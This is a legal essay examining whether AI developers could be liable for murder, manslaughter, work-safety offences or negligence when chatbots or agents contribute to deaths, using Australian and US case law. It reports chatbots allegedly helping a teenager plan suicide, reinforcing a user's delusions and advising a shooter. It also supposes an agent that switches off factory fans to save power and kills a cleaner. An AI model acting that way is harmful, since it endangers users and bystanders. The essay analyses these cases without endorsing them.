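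Contributors also worried about who would be most harmed by a lower threshold. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people make up about 1 per cent of Victoria's population but were about 9 per cent of the people charged with recklessly causing serious injury over five years. County Court judges expected vulnerable suspects to be more likely than others to agree in a police interview that they had known an injury was possible.

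The Victorian Law Reform Commission concluded that the test should stay as it was and that Parliament did not need to legislate it. Its *Executive summary* explains that the Commission found no obvious gap in the available charges and that appeals about recklessness were rare. The report went to Parliament on 28 May 2024, and the Victorian government seems not to have published a response.

Some of these arguments have little force when the defendant is an AI developer. A company has lawyers present when investigators question it, and it may have months to think about a risk that a man in a street fight has a second to consider. The argument about breadth does have force, because anyone who supplies a widely used product knows it could hurt somebody.

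### When a partner in crime kills

In New South Wales, an accomplice can be convicted of murder even if he foresaw a killing only as a possibility. Suppose two men agree to rob a shop, and one knows that the other carries a knife. The man with the knife stabs the shopkeeper to death, intending to kill him. His partner is also guilty of murder if he foresaw that this might happen and went ahead with the robbery, even if he had not agreed to any killing and thought it unlikely. Lawyers call this extended joint criminal enterprise, because it extends an accomplice's liability beyond the crime that the group planned.

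In *Miller v The Queen* (2016), the High Court reconsidered the rule six months after the United Kingdom's Supreme Court had abandoned a similar one in *R v Jogee*. The High Court kept the rule by a majority, with Justice Gageler dissenting. The majority reasoned that the accomplice was to blame for joining a crime and continuing with it while aware of what a companion might do. They also did not want to change the rule separately from the rest of homicide law.

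A man who kills someone without intending to is guilty of reckless murder only if he thought death probable, yet an accomplice who never touched the victim can be guilty of murder after foreseeing only that death was possible. This seems backwards, and Cato (1990), in *Foresight of Murder and Complicity in Unlawful Joint Enterprises Where Death Results*, argued that it was wrong because an accomplice has less control over the death than the killer does. He wrote that the law should require at least as much foresight from the accomplice as from the killer. The best answer is that the accomplice has already chosen to take part in a serious crime, and that somebody in the group must have committed murder in the full sense. That explains why the accomplice deserves punishment for the death, but less clearly why the conviction should be for murder when manslaughter was available.

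A developer and a user normally lack the shared criminal plan on which this rule depends. The plan need not be put into words, but the parties must have reached an understanding to commit a crime together. A company that sells access to a chatbot agrees to provide a service for a fee, usually on terms that forbid criminal use. It may foresee that some customers will break those terms, but that does not make it a party to their plans. The employee in the chatbot case may know exactly what the user intends, but she has not agreed with him to commit a crime.

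The analysis would change if a business supplied a model to an extortion gang under an agreement to share the proceeds, knowing that the gang might murder someone who refused to pay. A person who helps a criminal without such an agreement may be liable as an ordinary accessory, but the requirements are different.

### Offences that require no awareness

Lavender was guilty of manslaughter even though he did not notice the danger to the boy he ran over. The usual test for manslaughter by criminal negligence comes from *Nydam v R* (1977), a Victorian case. The accused must have done the fatal act consciously and voluntarily, and the act must have fallen so far short of the care a reasonable person would have taken, and created such a high risk of death or grievous bodily harm, that it deserves criminal punishment. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness* (2024) observes that criminal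 negligence is not really a state of mind, because it depends on an objective standard of care.

Under the *Nydam* test, the prosecution need prove little about what the accused knew, but it must prove a high risk and a gross failure to deal with it. A reckless injury, by contrast, can begin with a risk that the accused thought small. An employee who misreads one ambiguous conversation has probably not been criminally negligent. A prosecutor would have a much better case against a manager who deletes several hundred unread warnings about threats to kill because the team has missed its targets. Manslaughter by an unlawful and dangerous act requires a lower degree of danger, namely that a reasonable person would have realised that the act carried an appreciable risk of serious injury. But the act must itself be a crime, and running a chatbot ordinarily is not.

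Work safety legislation is aimed more directly at companies. Section 19 of the Work Health and Safety Act 2011 (NSW) requires a business to protect its workers and to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its work does not risk the health and safety of other people, including members of the public.

The most serious offence of exposing someone to danger under the Work Health and Safety Act 2011 (NSW) is the Category 1 offence in section 31. A person or company with a safety duty commits it by exposing someone protected by that duty, without reasonable excuse, to a risk of death or serious injury or illness, if the conduct was grossly negligent or the accused was reckless about the risk. The offence doesn't require anyone to be hurt. Parliament added gross negligence in 2020, so a prosecutor no longer has to prove that anyone in the business was aware of the risk. If the prosecutor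 relies on recklessness instead, *Aubrey* suggests that awareness of a possible death or serious injury would be enough.

In 2024 Parliament created the offence of industrial manslaughter. A business or one of its officers commits the offence if their gross negligence causes the death of someone to whom they owe a safety duty, which can include a member of the public. An individual faces up to 25 years in prison, the same maximum as for ordinary manslaughter, and a company faces a fine of up to $20 million. Courts will probably interpret "gross negligence" much as they do in other manslaughter cases.

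These offences would readily apply if a crane fell on a pedestrian, but it is uncertain whether they apply to the poisoned housemate. Section 19 covers risks that arise from work carried out as part of the business, and a prosecutor could argue that training a model and reviewing flagged conversations are work. The developer could answer that the danger came from what a customer did at home, long after its employees had finished building the product. It could add that Parliament designed the Act for unsafe workplaces and work practices, not for every harm that follows from a sale. If the developer had no operations in Australia, it would also dispute whether the Act applied to it.

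### Civil negligence

The threshold is lower again when someone sues for compensation. Under section 5B of the Civil Liability Act 2002 (NSW), a defendant was negligent in failing to take a precaution only if they knew or ought to have known of the risk, the risk was "not insignificant", and a reasonable person in their position would have taken the precaution. To decide what a reasonable person would have done, the court considers the probability of the harm, its likely seriousness, the burden of taking the precaution, and the social utility of the activity that created the risk.

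Under these rules, a small chance of death can be enough. If the employee thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the housemate would die, the risk would be too low for murder. In a civil claim, the court would weigh that risk and the gravity of a death against the few minutes needed to suspend the account, and could easily find that a reasonable reviewer would have suspended it.

The result might be different if the claimant argued that the company should have blocked every question about poisons. That precaution would also deny answers to nurses, farmers, novelists and parents whose child has just swallowed something, so its burden would be far greater and the lost benefit would count against requiring it. The claimant would still have to show that the company owed the housemate a duty of care and that its failure to take the precaution caused the death.

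### Substantial risks, and dangers that harm nobody

The American Model Penal Code contains another definition of recklessness. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Code in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, and many states have adopted parts of it. Under the Code, a person is reckless if he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the defendant's situation, given the purpose of the defendant's conduct and the circumstances the defendant knew about.

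A reckless killing is manslaughter under the Code, but it becomes murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". An American jury could therefore convict the man with the one-in-six revolver of murder without deciding whether death was "probable", and it could take into account that he had no good reason to create any risk. This test is flexible but uncertain, because a "substantial" risk has no fixed percentage either and "extreme indifference" is largely a moral judgment.

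Australia's federal Criminal Code defines recklessness as awareness of a substantial risk that it is unjustifiable to take. In the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Proposed alternative definitions of recklessness*, the legal academic Steven Tudor criticises both "probable" and "possible" because they make recklessness look like a question of how likely the harm is. He would have juries also consider the seriousness of the harm and the social value of the act, but only if research showed that jurors could understand and apply such a test. His proposal suits AI cases in one respect, because the likelihood of a death is often what a developer knows least about. However, it would also make a jury's decision harder for the developer to predict.

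Some offences punish creating danger even if no one is harmed. In Victoria, a person who recklessly endangers someone's life faces up to ten years in prison, and one who recklessly exposes someone to a danger of serious injury faces up to five. The Model Penal Code has a comparable offence but treats it as a misdemeanour. New South Wales has no general offence of this kind, though its Crimes Act punishes specific ways of creating danger, such as administering poison so as to endanger life.

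Victoria's courts also apply the "probable" threshold to these offences, but they require only that the danger of death be probable, not death itself. The man with the revolver knows that pulling the trigger will put the stranger in danger, although the stranger will probably live. An employee who puts the housemate's chance of dying at 12 per cent could think death unlikely and still know that the housemate's life is in danger. On an endangerment charge, the prosecution would also not have to prove that the company caused a death, but it would still have to prove that the company's own conduct created the danger.

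Stark (2019) argues in *The Reasonableness in Recklessness* that recklessness normally requires a reasonable belief that one is exposing others to a risk, a limit especially relevant to endangerment. An engineer who believed on absurd grounds that a harmless model was about to kill its users would therefore not usually be reckless for leaving it running. Without a limit like this, a prosecutor could treat an employee's far-fetched fear as evidence of a crime.

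The table compares the thresholds. Where a threshold refers to a reasonable person, the prosecutor or claimant does not have to prove that the defendant noticed the danger.

| Offence or claim | What must be foreseen | By whom | How likely | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless murder (NSW) | Death | The accused | Probable | Life in prison |
| Murder by extended joint criminal enterprise (NSW) | A murder by a partner in another crime | The accused | Possible | Life in prison |
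| Recklessly causing grievous bodily harm (NSW) | Actual bodily harm | The accused | Possible | 10 years |
| Recklessly causing serious injury (Victoria) | Serious injury | The accused | Probable | 15 years |
| Recklessly endangering life (Victoria) | Danger of death | The accused | Danger probable; death need not be | 10 years |
| Manslaughter by criminal negligence (NSW) | Death or grievous bodily harm | A reasonable person | High risk | 25 years |
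| Industrial manslaughter (NSW) | Danger to someone protected by a safety duty | A reasonable person | Enough to make the conduct grossly negligent | 25 years; $20 million for a company |
| Category 1 work safety offence (NSW) | Death, or serious injury or illness | The accused if reckless; a reasonable person if grossly negligent | Probably "possible" if reckless; no fixed level if grossly negligent | Prison for individuals; multimillion-dollar fines for companies |
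| Reckless manslaughter (Model Penal Code) | Death | The accused | Substantial and unjustifiable risk | 10 years under the Code; states set their own |
| Reckless endangerment (Model Penal Code) | Danger of death or serious injury | The accused | Substantial and unjustifiable risk | 1 year under the Code; states set their own |
| Civil negligence (NSW) | Harm | The defendant or a reasonable person | Foreseeable and "not insignificant" | No criminal penalty; compensation |

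## Can releasing or running a model be the act that causes a death?

A person is guilty of reckless murder only if they caused the death, however likely they thought it was. This requirement may protect AI developers more than the requirement that the accused foresaw death as probable. If a sane adult uses a chatbot's answers to poison somebody, an Australian court would probably decide that the user caused the death and the company did not, even if the company had thought the poisoning likely. The company would have a weaker defence if the user was a child or deluded, or if an AI agent caused the death without any person choosing it. No court seems to have applied the New South Wales test to an AI developer, so these are predictions.

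### Six things the company might have done

The Judicial Commission of New South Wales' *Causation*, another chapter of the bench book, distinguishes two kinds of dispute. The accused may admit an act but deny that it caused the death, or may deny having done anything that caused it. An AI company could raise both disputes, since its conduct spans many months and involves hundreds of people.

Suppose the company in the housemate case finished training its model in January, released it in March and updated it in June. In August a product manager switched off a filter that blocked questions about poisons, because nurses had complained about it. The user began asking his questions on a Monday in September, the employee read them on Wednesday, and the housemate died on Friday.

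| Conduct | Who acted | When | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Researchers and engineers | Up to January | That the model was learning about poisons along with the rest of chemistry |
| Releasing it | The executives who approved the release | March | Test results, including how often the model gave dangerous answers |
| Updating it | Engineers and the executives who approved the update | June | New test results, and three months of reports about misuse |
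| Removing the filter | The product manager | August | What the filter had been blocking, and how often |
| Generating one reply | No employee; the software ran automatically | Monday to Friday | What the user had typed, if an automatic flag counts as anyone's knowledge |
| Keeping the account open | The employee | From Wednesday | That this user planned to poison this housemate |

Removing the filter looks most like an ordinary criminal act, because one person, the manager, did it deliberately on a particular day. But the manager was thinking about nurses and had never heard of the user. The employee knew about the user and his plan, but she changed nothing.

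Generating a reply is the hardest item to classify because it comes closest to the death, yet no human decided to send it. A man who rigs a shotgun to fire at burglars acts when he sets the trap, not when somebody trips the wire, and a court might similarly say that the company acted when it put the model online. The relevant knowledge would then be what the executives foresaw in March. A prosecutor would prefer to say that the company acts whenever its servers produce an answer, as a shop with a vending machine makes a new sale to each customer. That would move the act to September, but the prosecutor would still need to show that a person knew about the conversation, or rely on a rule that treats the software's data as the company's knowledge.

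### Dangers discovered after release

A person who sells a car and learns a week later that its brakes are faulty did not sell it recklessly. In *Koani v The Queen*, a 2017 case about a fatal shotgun blast, the High Court treated it as axiomatic that the act and the murderous intent must coincide. The Queensland courts also require knowledge to coincide with the act.

Their requirement of knowledge at each act applies both when the Crown says that several acts together caused the death and when it cannot say which act was fatal. New South Wales courts do not have to follow a Queensland bench book, but the two states' tests are so similar that the reasoning should apply there too.

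A prosecutor in the housemate case would therefore do best to treat the training, the release and the missing filter as background and rely only on what happened after Wednesday. But if the chatbot had already explained the whole method by Tuesday, the company could argue that its later answers made no difference. The prosecutor would then need something like a Thursday reply that corrected the dose or persuaded the user not to wait. Hastening a death can count as causing it, even if the victim would soon have died of a disease, as the NSW appeal court held in *Baker v R* (2023).

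The timing rule also treats developers differently according to how they distribute their models. Suppose the company learns in July that users can easily get round the model's refusals and that a death is likely to follow. If it runs the model as a service, it keeps supplying answers after learning this. If it instead published the model in March for anyone to download, a user may be running a copy on a home computer, and the company may have done nothing since learning of the danger. In that case, the Crown could complain only that the company failed to warn people.

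This result is odd because it favors the developer with less control over its product. Nothing in the murder test corrects this, but the negligence standard can, because a reasonable developer that knows it can never recall a model would test it more carefully before publishing it.

### The methadone case

In a New South Wales murder trial, the jury asks whether the accused's act was a "substantial or significant" cause of the death. It need not be the only cause, or even the main one. The Judicial Commission of New South Wales tells jurors to apply common sense instead of looking for scientific or philosophical proof. The wording comes from *Royall*, in which Kelly Healey fell from the window of a sixth-floor flat during a violent argument with Royall. The Crown said that he pushed her, that she fell while avoiding a blow, or that she jumped to escape him. A victim who jumps in terror breaks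 the chain of causation only if her reaction to the threat is unreasonable or irrational.

Somebody else's decision does not necessarily break the chain of causation either. In the High Court of Australia's *Swan v The Queen* (2020), a man armed with a machete had broken into a flat in Redfern and attacked its 78-year-old occupant, Mr Kormilets, who survived with brain damage and needed constant care. Nearly eight months later, Kormilets broke his hip. Surgery would probably have saved him, but his son and the doctors agreed to give him only comfort care, and he died. The High Court upheld Swan's murder conviction because the jury could find that the effects of the attack had substantially contributed to the decision not to operate. *Homicide and causation*, an article in the state solicitors' journal, LSJ, notes that nobody suggested the attackers could have foreseen these later events.

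*Swan* is less helpful to someone prosecuting an AI developer than it looks, because Kormilets's son was responding to terrible injuries that Swan had inflicted. The chatbot company did not injure its user or put him in a position where poisoning the housemate was a sensible response. A closer comparison is *Burns v The Queen* (2012), a High Court of Australia case about someone who supplied something dangerous to an adult who chose to use it.

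Natalie Burns and her husband were patients in a Sydney methadone programme and sold some of their methadone to friends and acquaintances, according to *Natalie Burns v The Queen* (2012), the High Court of Australia's summary of the case. On 9 February 2007 David Hay came to their flat to buy some. He had already taken too much of a prescription drug and reacted badly to the combination. Burns asked him to leave. Someone found his body the next day in a toilet block behind the building. A jury convicted Burns of manslaughter.

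The High Court quashed Burns's conviction and acquitted her. The Crown had conceded that supplying the methadone was not in itself a dangerous act, and five judges accepted this in a joint judgment. They reasoned that the danger arose when Hay took the drug, and that the legal cause of his death was his taking it, not Burns's selling it. Hay was a sane adult who knew that the drug was methadone. He did not know how it would interact with the medicine he had already taken, but the judges said that a foolish decision made in ignorance of the likely effects was still "voluntary and informed".

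The state's appeal court had reasoned that the more predictable a person's response is, the more readily the law should treat the earlier act as its cause. The High Court judges rejected this because it would "radically change" the nature of the inquiry. They quoted the criminal law scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote that urging someone to do something may make it much more likely but does not cause it the way a stove causes a kettle to boil.

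This is the most important part of the judgment for AI developers. A company that was 95 per cent sure a user would commit murder would have the foresight that *Crabbe* requires, but predicting the user's choice would not make the company the cause of it.

*Burns* is strong authority, though not conclusive. It was a manslaughter case, the Crown had conceded the main point, and neither side had asked the court to adopt the predictability approach. Justice Heydon accepted the concession only because nobody argued against it. Chief Justice French agreed about causation but was wary of the House of Lords' answer to a similar question, that a supplier is "never" guilty when a fully informed and responsible adult takes the drug. Scottish courts reject that answer and may hold a reckless supplier responsible for a death even if the buyer took the drug deliberately. However, the joint judgment in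 *Burns* drew its principle from *Royall*, a New South Wales murder case.

### Users who kill, and users who die

The principle in *Burns* seems to apply even more clearly when the user kills somebody else. The joint judgment quotes the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, who wrote that a person who creates a situation is normally relieved of responsibility when someone else freely and deliberately exploits it. The poisoner in the chatbot case did this. Unless he was insane, coerced or mistaken about what he was doing, he caused the housemate's death, and the company did not commit murder by running the service. This would probably be the result even if the employee had been certain that the user would kill the housemate.

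The same would probably be true of a real case in Canada. McHugh (2026) reports in *When The AI Says To Kill* that a teenager shot eight people dead in February 2026 after discussing gun violence with ChatGPT. About a dozen OpenAI employees had suggested reporting her to the police months earlier, but the company's leaders decided that her messages did not meet their criteria. A New South Wales court would first ask whether the shooter had acted freely, regardless of what those employees foresaw. Her age and mental state would affect the answer.

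An adult of sound mind who asks a chatbot about suicide and then takes their own life is in much the same position as Hay. The limit that *IL v The Queen* placed on section 18 would be a further obstacle to a murder charge. Section 31C of the Crimes Act creates separate offences of aiding a suicide, punishable by up to ten years in prison, and of inciting or counselling one, punishable by up to five. These offences fit such a case much better than murder does, but a prosecutor would still have to identify someone at the company who had the necessary state of mind.

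*Burns* leaves more room for liability when the user is not a fully responsible adult. French listed exceptions that the House of Lords had recognised for the young, the vulnerable, people not fully responsible for their actions, and people acting under duress, deception or mistake. Scottish judges had also held that supplying solvents to children could be a cause of their injuries from inhaling the fumes.

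Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself. His parents are suing OpenAI, and McHugh reports that ChatGPT first encouraged him to seek support, later gave him technical help with his plan, and advised him against leaving a sign in view that might have led his parents to stop him. *Burns* sets no age at which a choice becomes free, so a court would have to consider how mature and how ill Raine was. If the court found that the decision was not truly his own, a prosecutor could argue that this was a killing through the victim's own hands, as when a murderer tricks somebody into drinking poison, and that the rule about suicide did not apply.

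Christian Faith Madison, 29, died after walking onto an interstate highway in Alabama. Her family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her belief that she was a prophet, even after she told it that she had been in hospital for her mental health and feared she was delusional. If those facts were proved, it would be hard to describe her as an adult of sound mind making an informed choice, so OpenAI could not easily rely on *Burns*. The Crown would still have to prove that the chatbot's replies substantially contributed to her death and were not merely absorbed into an existing delusion.

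Pressure on the victim can matter as well as the victim's vulnerability. In 2017 a Massachusetts court sentenced Michelle Carter to 15 months in prison after she urged her boyfriend to kill himself and told him to get back into a truck filling with carbon monoxide. The state's highest court accepted that her pressure had overcome his will. A New South Wales court might treat months of manipulative messages as comparable to intimidation, but a chatbot's polite answer to one factual question is very different.

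A false answer is harder to classify. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, the chatbot wrongly says they are, and the user dies. In *Burns*, the Crown's case failed even though Hay was ignorant about mixing drugs, but Burns had not told him anything false about it. This user relied on an assurance from the company's own product, so a court could reasonably say the user's choice was not informed. But an isolated mistake like this would hardly be murder, because nobody at the company would have expected it to kill anyone.

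### When no person makes the final decision

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running software or operating equipment, as well as write answers. Suppose a factory gives an agent control of its ventilation and tells it to reduce the electricity bill. One night the agent turns off the extractor fans, and a cleaner dies from the fumes. No adult of sound mind chose to harm her, so the reasoning in *Burns* does not apply.

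A court would probably treat the agent as a machine that the companies had set going. The factory and the developer could both be causes of the death, because the law does not require a jury to choose a principal cause. The developer would argue that its contribution was insignificant compared with the factory's decision to let software control the fans. That would be a good argument if the developer had sold a general-purpose model, but a poor one if it had designed the agent for factories and tested it on ventilation systems.

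The judges in *Burns* relied on the idea that sane adults are responsible for their choices. The more independent an agent seems, the more tempted a developer will be to argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation. But an agent cannot be tried or imprisoned, so treating it as a responsible person would leave nobody answerable for the death. A supervisor's approval would not necessarily help the company either, because a person who approves a plan without being able to see the danger has not made an informed choice.

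With agents, then, the dispute would shift from causation to foresight. A developer that never imagined the fans might shut off is not guilty of reckless murder. But if the same agent had nearly killed two workers the week before, and an engineer who expected it to happen again left it running, the Crown would have an act that caused the death and a person who foresaw that death was probable. Its murder case would be much stronger than in the poisoning example, even though someone in that example intended to kill.

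### Failing to step in

Section 18 covers acts, and also failures to act when the law required the accused to do something. The judges said in *Burns* that a person is generally free to refuse to hold out a hand to someone "drowning in the shallow pool". A duty to act can come from a statute, a contract, a relationship such as parent and child, or a decision to take charge of a helpless person.

The jury in *Burns* could also have convicted the defendant for not calling an ambulance. The High Court held that she had no duty to call one, because Hay was an acquaintance, she had not taken on his care, and she had not hidden him from people who might have helped. The judges found it incongruous to punish drug dealers severely for selling drugs while requiring them to take reasonable care of their customers. They thought Parliament should create any such duty for suppliers.

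Leaving an account open is partly an act, because the company keeps supplying answers, and partly an omission, because the employee fails to close it. Her contract might give her a duty to act, since her job was to review dangerous conversations. In *R v Pittwood*, an English case from 1902, a court convicted a railway gatekeeper of manslaughter after he left a crossing gate open and a train hit a cart. His duty arose from his contract with the railway, but it existed to protect people using the crossing. A prosecutor could say the same about an employee whose job is to protect people from dangerous users. She could reply that the gatekeeper controlled the only barrier between the cart and the train, while she controls one of many sources of information.

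The company may also owe a duty if it created the danger itself. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress on fire, and went to sleep in the next room. The House of Lords upheld his arson conviction because he had done nothing about a danger he had created. The judges in *Burns* did not decide whether Australian law includes this principle. They distinguished *Miller* because Hay had put himself in danger by taking the drug, and the chatbot company would no doubt argue that its user had created the danger to the housemate. That argument is less convincing if the company removed a filter and then watched the poisoning questions arrive, and weaker still if the company's own agent turned off the fans.

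The judges also noted that Burns lacked the control found in relationships where the law imposes a duty to act. A company that can suspend an account in seconds has more control than she did, at least over its service. Even a company with a duty to act could dispute causation, because the user might have opened another account, used a rival's chatbot or gone to a library. The Crown would have to prove that the company's failure to stop him made a substantial difference.

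### Could the company be an accessory?

Under section 346 of the Crimes Act, an accessory who helps or encourages a murder beforehand can be convicted of the murder itself. The accessory need not have caused the death, so the user's free choice does not prevent a conviction. But the Crown must prove more about what the accessory knew and intended than it would in a trial for reckless murder.

Under the model direction in the Judicial Commission of New South Wales' *Criminal Trial Courts Bench Book* (2024), an accessory must have intentionally done something to help or encourage the crime. At the time, the accessory must have known all the essential facts that would make the other person's conduct a crime, including that person's state of mind. The help must also have been "aimed at" the crime. Merely knowing that somebody plans a murder, or silently approving of it, does not make a person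 an accessory. But the accessory need not know who the killer is, so a customer's use of a false name would not help an AI company's defence.

The leading case is *Giorgianni v The Queen* (1985), decided in the same year as *Crabbe*. Another man was driving Giorgianni's truck when its brakes failed, and five people died in the crash. The Crown charged Giorgianni with helping to commit a dangerous driving offence. According to slides published by the NSW Public Defenders, the High Court held that he had to know the facts that made the driving dangerous, and that recklessness about them was not enough. Chief Justice Gibbs reasoned that words such as "help", "encourage" and "persuade" imply a particular state of mind, even when the driver's own offence requires none. Three other judges said it was not enough to believe that the criminal conduct was possible or even probable.

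Under *Giorgianni*, therefore, the state of mind that is enough for reckless murder is not enough for liability for helping with a murder. A developer that releases a model while believing that somebody will probably use it to kill does not know the essential facts of any particular murder and is not aiming to help with one. If the killer is a sane adult, *Burns* protects the developer from a murder charge based on causing the death and *Giorgianni* protects it from one based on helping, so a developer that foresaw probable misuse may not be liable for murder at all.

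The employee in the chatbot case is more exposed to liability, because she knows who is in danger and what the user intends. Whether she intends to help him is debatable. In *National Coal Board v Gamble*, an English case from 1959, Justice Devlin said that a man who sells a gun for use in a murder can be an accessory even if he cares only about the money. Under that approach, a manager who read the conversation and told staff to keep answering because the user paid for a premium account could be guilty, even if he did not want anyone to die. The phrase "aimed at" in the NSW direction suggests a stricter test, and an employee who simply did nothing would also have the defence that she gave no help.

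Words alone can make someone an accessory to a crime. According to LEAP Legal Software's *Blundell v R*, an AI-generated summary of a 2019 decision, a jury had convicted a man over text and Facebook messages he sent before another man committed a murder. The NSW appeal court ordered a new trial, partly because the judge had not told the jurors that recklessness was not enough. The judge had also wrongly described the encouragement as one continuous act that lasted until the killing. If the same approach applied to a chatbot, the Crown could not treat a model's answers as continuing assistance and then rely on what an employee learned afterwards. According to the summary, however, help may count if it made the crime more likely, even if the killer did not know it had influenced him.

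### Twitter and the gun makers

The United States Supreme Court has considered in two civil cases how far a business is responsible for customers whom it expects to do harm. Neither case binds an Australian court, but the judges drew on the criminal law of aiding and abetting and reached conclusions similar to those in *Giorgianni*.

In *Twitter v Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They said the companies knew the group was using their services to recruit and raise money, that their algorithms recommended its material, and that they had not done enough to remove it. The court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had supplied the same services to everyone, their algorithms matched any material to users who might like it, and the relatives had shown no close connection between those services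 and the attack. The judges thought that failing to remove the group was passive, and that holding the companies liable for it would make any communications business responsible for customers' crimes that it had failed to stop.

*Smith & Wesson v Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) was also unanimous. Mexico alleged that American gun companies knowingly supplied dealers who sold weapons to traffickers. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, but not if they knowingly break gun laws or help others do so. The judges accepted that some dealers made illegal sales and that the manufacturers knew it, but held that this was not enough. Mexico had not identified particular criminal sales that the manufacturers had assisted, and the judges regarded the failure to police dealers more strictly as indifference rather than participation.

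An AI developer would compare itself to Twitter, since it offers one service to millions of people and does not want them to commit crimes. The comparison is imperfect because Twitter carried messages that terrorists had written, whereas a chatbot composes an answer to a would-be killer's question. The court in *Taamneh* also left room for liability where a business provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that supplying it to a terrorist group would count as assistance. A model that helps somebody make a biological weapon might well fall within that exception.

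An older American case shows how much intent matters. In 1993 James Perry killed three people after studying the manual *Hit Man*, and McHugh reports that he followed at least 20 of its instructions. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin Press, for aiding and abetting murder. For the purposes of a preliminary ruling, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use its books to plan killings. A federal appeals court allowed the case to go ahead in 1997, and Paladin later settled. A chatbot is far more responsive than the manual was, but few AI companies would concede such an intent for their own products.

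### The Florida investigation

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. According to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026), he alleged that ChatGPT gave the suspect, Phoenix Ikner, specific advice about weapons, timing and location. Prosecutors had already initially reviewed the chat logs.

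Uthmeier relies on a Florida law that treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, as guilty as the person who commits it. "If ChatGPT were a person," he said in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), "it would be facing charges for murder". But under Florida's standard jury instruction, a principal must have consciously intended that the crime be committed. If a friend had given Ikner the same advice, jurors could have considered what the friend understood and wanted. Uthmeier's comparison assumes that ChatGPT had this intent, and it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about Ikner or meant to help him.

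The prosecutors seem to be looking for such people. They subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also asked for organisation charts and a list of employees who worked on ChatGPT. These records could show who was responsible for handling dangerous conversations and what their instructions were. But a careless policy would be better evidence of negligence than of an intention to help a gunman.

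OpenAI denies responsibility. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the company's spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal or harmful. She added that OpenAI had volunteered information to the police and was still cooperating. The public availability of the answers is only a partial defence, because someone who tells a killer when a building will be crowded can be an accessory even if the timetable is on the internet. But it makes it harder to prove that anyone at the company knew what the questions were for.

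Under New South Wales law, the prosecution would face the same difficulties as in the poisoning case. If Ikner was a sane adult acting freely, he, not OpenAI, caused the deaths. To convict the company as an accessory, the Crown would have to prove that it knew of his plan and intended to help, but Uthmeier has not publicly identified any employee who read the conversations before the shooting.

Uthmeier has acknowledged that the investigation is in "uncharted territory". He has since filed a civil suit, and WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that he wants new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid crimes. In late September, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described criminal charges as a possibility. Florida appears not to have charged OpenAI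 by early December 2026.

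## Does knowing that some users will die count as knowing that death is probable?

A developer can be almost certain that somebody will die because of its model and still think a death extremely unlikely in any particular conversation. Whether it foresees death as probable depends on how many conversations a court counts together, and no Australian court seems to have decided how many to count. If the model is a generally useful product, knowing its likely overall death toll would probably not make the developer a murderer. But the wording of the murder test gives the developer only weak protection, and a better defence is the rule that some acts are lawful even when the person doing them expects a death.

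All of this assumes that the company caused the death, which *Burns* makes doubtful whenever a responsible adult chose the fatal act.

### How small risks add up

Let p be the chance that one person's use of a service causes a death in a given year, and let n be the number of users. The chance that one person's use causes no death that year is 1 − p. If the users' risks are independent, meaning that one death makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of no deaths among all n users is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one death is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

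For illustration, the table uses an invented value for p, 1 in 100 million, because nobody seems to have measured the real one.

| Users | Period | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | A year | 0.01 | About 1% |
| 69 million | A year | 0.69 | About 50% |
| 1 billion | A year | 10 | More than 99.99% |
| 1 billion | A month | 0.83 | About 57% |
| 1 billion | A day | 0.03 | About 2.7% |

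Each user's risk stays tiny, but the chance that some user will die grows with the number of users and the length of the period considered. A company that decides every morning whether to run its service for another day faces a small chance of a death that day, even with a billion users. If it decides once a year, a death during that year is practically certain. *Crabbe* gives no guidance on which period to use, because a truck driven through the wall of a bar kills people at once.

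Whether the fatal act is the release of the model or a single reply makes an even bigger difference. Executives who approve a release can consider everyone who will ever use the model, but if the act is a reply, only one conversation counts. If a user has 500 equally risky conversations a year, each one has a 1 in 50 billion chance of resulting in a death. The same company could therefore have foreseen the same death as nearly certain or almost impossible, depending on which act counts.

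Counting all the users together would also treat some careful companies worse than careless ones. If a start-up has a million users and its chatbot is ten times as dangerous as the one in the table, its chance of causing a death in a year is about 9.5 per cent, so it does not foresee a probable death. The company with a billion users does foresee one, although each of its users faces a tenth of the risk. If that company split into a thousand firms of a million users each, every firm's chance would fall to about 1 per cent, but no user would be safer.

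The near-certainty in the table also depends on knowing p. Researchers at the company might think values of 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100 billion equally plausible. With a billion users, a death is practically certain at the first value and has a 1 per cent chance at the second, so the average is about 50 per cent. Those researchers could honestly say that they did not know whether to expect a death.

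Probability is also different from the expected number of deaths. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) considers the release of a new model that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected toll is 8,000, which is 800 times the toll in the billion-user example. Häggström describes this as a great many corpses for a single technical product, though he does not think the calculation alone proves that the release would be wrong. But the chance of any death from this cause is still one in a million, so an executive who released the model would not have foreseen death as probable. The murder test does not depend on how many people might die, so it is a poor measure of the largest risks.

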